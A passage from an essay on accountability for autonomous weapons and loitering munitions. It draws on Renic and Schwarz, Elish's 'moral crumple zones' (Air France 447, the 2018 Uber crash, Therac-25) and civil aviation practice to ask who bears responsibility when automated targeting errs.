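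The evidence suggests an unspoken norm but doesn't prove one. A catalogue of features shows what machines can do more than what officers consider acceptable. The accidents are cases in which supervision failed, so they can't show how often it worked. Standards may also shift toward more human control, since the Defense Science Board recommended more operator control after the Patriot shootings. Air defence crews, who face missiles that arrive within seconds, also have more reason to act quickly than operators of a munition that has half an hour to search for tanks. In a later report, *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, Bode and Watts examined whether loitering munitions have affected practices of human control since the 1980s.

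Even when the number is explicit, there is still the question of who should choose it. Schwarz discusses the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which MIT researchers asked people whom a driverless car should kill in an unavoidable crash. It collected nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The researchers said that policymakers should not simply follow the results, but Schwarz fears that people will mistake a count of preferences for ethical reasoning. A poll on how many buses a munition may hit would have the same weakness, and would probably exclude the people on the buses. In the title of a chapter in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Suchman proposes expanding human control "from Military Operations to Democratic Governance", which would at least include the voters of the state that uses the weapon.

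Defenders of the engineering argument can fairly reply that a published error rate is much easier to challenge than an unwritten habit. A parliament can ask why the army accepts an error rate of one in 500 instead of one in 5,000, and a newspaper can report the answer. On this point, armed forces need more engineering discipline. The reply fails if the army keeps the rate secret, or if the published rate covers the software but doesn't account for the operator having less and less time to check it.

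### From "never" to "not yet"

Anthropic refused to supply models for fully autonomous weapons because the models were not yet reliable enough, which left open supplying them later. To explain the deeper source of this thinking, Schwarz draws on the philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote in the mid-twentieth century that people feel ashamed beside their own products, because manufacturers can keep improving a machine while human beings remain much as they were born. People who think machines can always be improved will treat any failure as a fault in the current version, and never as a reason not to build the machine at all.

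Some critics object to autonomous weapons even when they work as intended. Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* defends the intuition that autonomous targeting is ethically problematic even where there is a strong case for it. Renic and Schwarz argue that the wrong lies in how a weapon selects its victims rather than in the injuries it causes. When software matches a person to a pattern, that person can't show that the pattern is misleading or appeal to anyone's mercy. On this view, even a correctly identified target is not treated as a human being.

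Renic and Schwarz support this with a history of what they call systematic killing, in which people classify their victims by a few characteristics and kill them through an orderly process that divides up responsibility. In the Second Boer War, the British army measured its success by a weekly "bag" of guerrillas killed, captured or wounded. Nazi camps sorted prisoners by coloured triangles on their uniforms. American commanders in Vietnam counted bodies, and their troops often treated anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothes as a potential enemy. Renic and Schwarz stress that they do not equate autonomous weapons with genocide. They use the extreme cases to show features that also appear in milder ones.

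To explain how ordinary people take part in such killing, Renic and Schwarz borrow three processes from the psychologist Herbert Kelman. Authorisation lets people treat an order as a substitute for their own judgement. Routinisation breaks the work into small tasks, so people have few chances to stop and think about its purpose. Dehumanisation makes the victims seem less than human. Renic and Schwarz expect autonomous weapons to strengthen all three, because an operator may defer to the software as she would to a superior, attend only to her own part of the procedure and see people as classified objects. Barack Obama said of his drone programme that the machinery "started becoming too easy", and that he had to remind everyone it was not target practice.

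The history is a strong answer to Arkin's hope that machines without anger would fight more humanely. Some of the worst killing in history was calm and well organised, and a lower error rate would not have made it any better. The history is weaker evidence about autonomous weapons, because people ran all of these systems and could have refused. Renic and Schwarz concede that people are not a "foolproof safeguard". They argue that a soldier can notice a child's face at a bus window and hold fire, even if many soldiers would not, whereas the munition cannot act on a reason for mercy that its designers left out.

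Their objection also applies most clearly to weapons that target people. A munition that searches for armoured vehicles kills the crews inside them, but so does an anti-tank mine, and few people think being killed by a mine is a greater indignity than being killed by a shell. Filler reports another reply: if software kills fewer civilians, the lives saved may outweigh the indignity of being killed by it. Those who reject that trade-off have to accept more deaths for the sake of the principle.

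Critics are partly responsible for turning "never" into "not yet". Renic and Schwarz themselves cite Suchman and the computer scientist Noel Sharkey for the argument that autonomous weapons lack the technology to distinguish civilians from combatants. That argument no longer holds if the technology arrives, and critics who relied on it then have no grounds to claim a loss. Only critics whose objection never depended on mistakes lose something real, because an official who tells them that the munition now recognises 99.9 per cent of tanks has not addressed their objection.

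### Blame that settles on the operator

The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly protect the technology's reputation by taking the blame for an accident, despite having had little control.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the aircraft's speed, so the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly the aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. At one point the nose was so high that the computer rejected the readings and stopped the stall warning. The warning sounded again whenever a pilot began to correct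 the mistake. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

French investigators blamed a combination of the crew's responses, their training and how the system presented information. American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

Elish traces part of the problem to the rules for certifying autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, even though decades of research show that people are bad at taking over suddenly. If the handover fails, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can be said to have malfunctioned.

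A reliability figure, and any engineering argument based on it, depends on where engineers draw the boundary of the system. Suppose the munition's specification says that an operator will check each label within ten seconds. If the munition labels a bus as a target and she doesn't catch the mistake, the army can record the strike as her error, and the munition's measured reliability stays as high as before. Over several years, the munition could build up an excellent record partly because some of its mistakes were recorded as operator errors.

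A similar pattern appeared after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had misidentified her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. The local police chief nevertheless said early on that Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. The driver was not simply a scapegoat, since she had been looking down shortly before the crash, but Uber had given her the job of monitoring an automated system, which people are known to do badly.

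Elish also describes a case where the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians could not see the fault, and investigators had worked for months before the press reported the case, so the manufacturer took most of the blame. This suggests the moral crumple zone is avoidable if investigators have time before the public settles on a culprit.

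She studies a small selection of cases, and looks at how the press and public assign blame rather than what courts decide. The military record also only partly fits her account. The Navy briefly censured an adviser on the Vincennes, but the Patriot crews were not punished and, as far as is known, neither was anyone above them. In armed forces, the greater danger may be that nobody is blamed.

Filler responds that responsibility should follow authority. If a US Navy ship collides through negligence while its captain is asleep, the Navy can remove her from command, because she was supposed to build a crew that could act responsibly without her. An army could likewise remove a senior officer who gave an operator ten munitions to watch at once. Filler expects resistance, since senior leaders can benefit when accountability falls on people below them. His rule would protect operators, but removing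 an officer satisfies the army's own standards and does not by itself give the families anything.

### Which losses come from the argument itself

Some of these losses come from the engineering argument itself, and others from people who misuse it. If a person could accept the whole argument and still avoid a loss, that loss probably comes from misuse.

The claim that better machines shrink the accountability problem clearly doesn't require anyone to blame the operator, and a careful engineer would count a bad handover as a fault in the design. The claim also leaves room for recording who accepted a risk and who set the tolerated error. In this argument, engineers can reduce unpredictability to "an acceptable level", so somebody has to accept the level that remains. People can easily use the phrase without saying who that is, but the omission is careless and avoidable.

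Someone who believes that killing by machine is wrong in principle, because of how the machine selects people, would object to it at any error rate. Anyone who claims that reducing unpredictability would remove the whole problem of responsibility has to treat this objection as mistaken or as really a complaint about errors. They may be able to show that it is mistaken, but only with a moral argument.

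Whether victims' families keep their claim depends on which version of the engineering argument people defend. Under the modest version, better machines greatly shrink the problem by preventing strikes. Families of the remaining victims still have the same claim as before, and an army that ignores them is using the argument carelessly. Under the ambitious version, a low enough error rate removes the problem. That version itself takes away the claim of families whose relatives were on the one bus the munition still hits, because it treats their case as already settled by the statistics.

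### What civil aviation does differently

Civil aviation suggests that armed forces could avoid the losses that come from carelessness. Under international rules, accident investigators look for causes to prevent further crashes, and leave blame and liability to others. American regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft. Airlines must compensate passengers' families up to a set amount even if no one is proven to be at fault. Elish, who criticises how the industry assigns blame, acknowledges that automation has made flying significantly safer. Aviation has therefore developed technical learning and named responsibility at the same time.

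The American rule about pilots has stayed the same for decades while computers have taken over most of the flying. A clear rule can therefore still hold a person responsible after they have lost much of the control that once justified the rule. An army that copied aviation would need to revise its list of responsible people whenever it transferred another task from a person to the munition.

The army that launched the munition could borrow much from the way airlines handle accidents. It could keep its technical inquiry separate from any decision about punishment, name the official who accepted the error rate, and pay the bus passengers' families whether or not anyone was careless. None of this requires a better munition. But airlines adopted these practices under pressure from customers who could refuse to fly and governments that could ground their aircraft. The families have no comparable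 power over the army.
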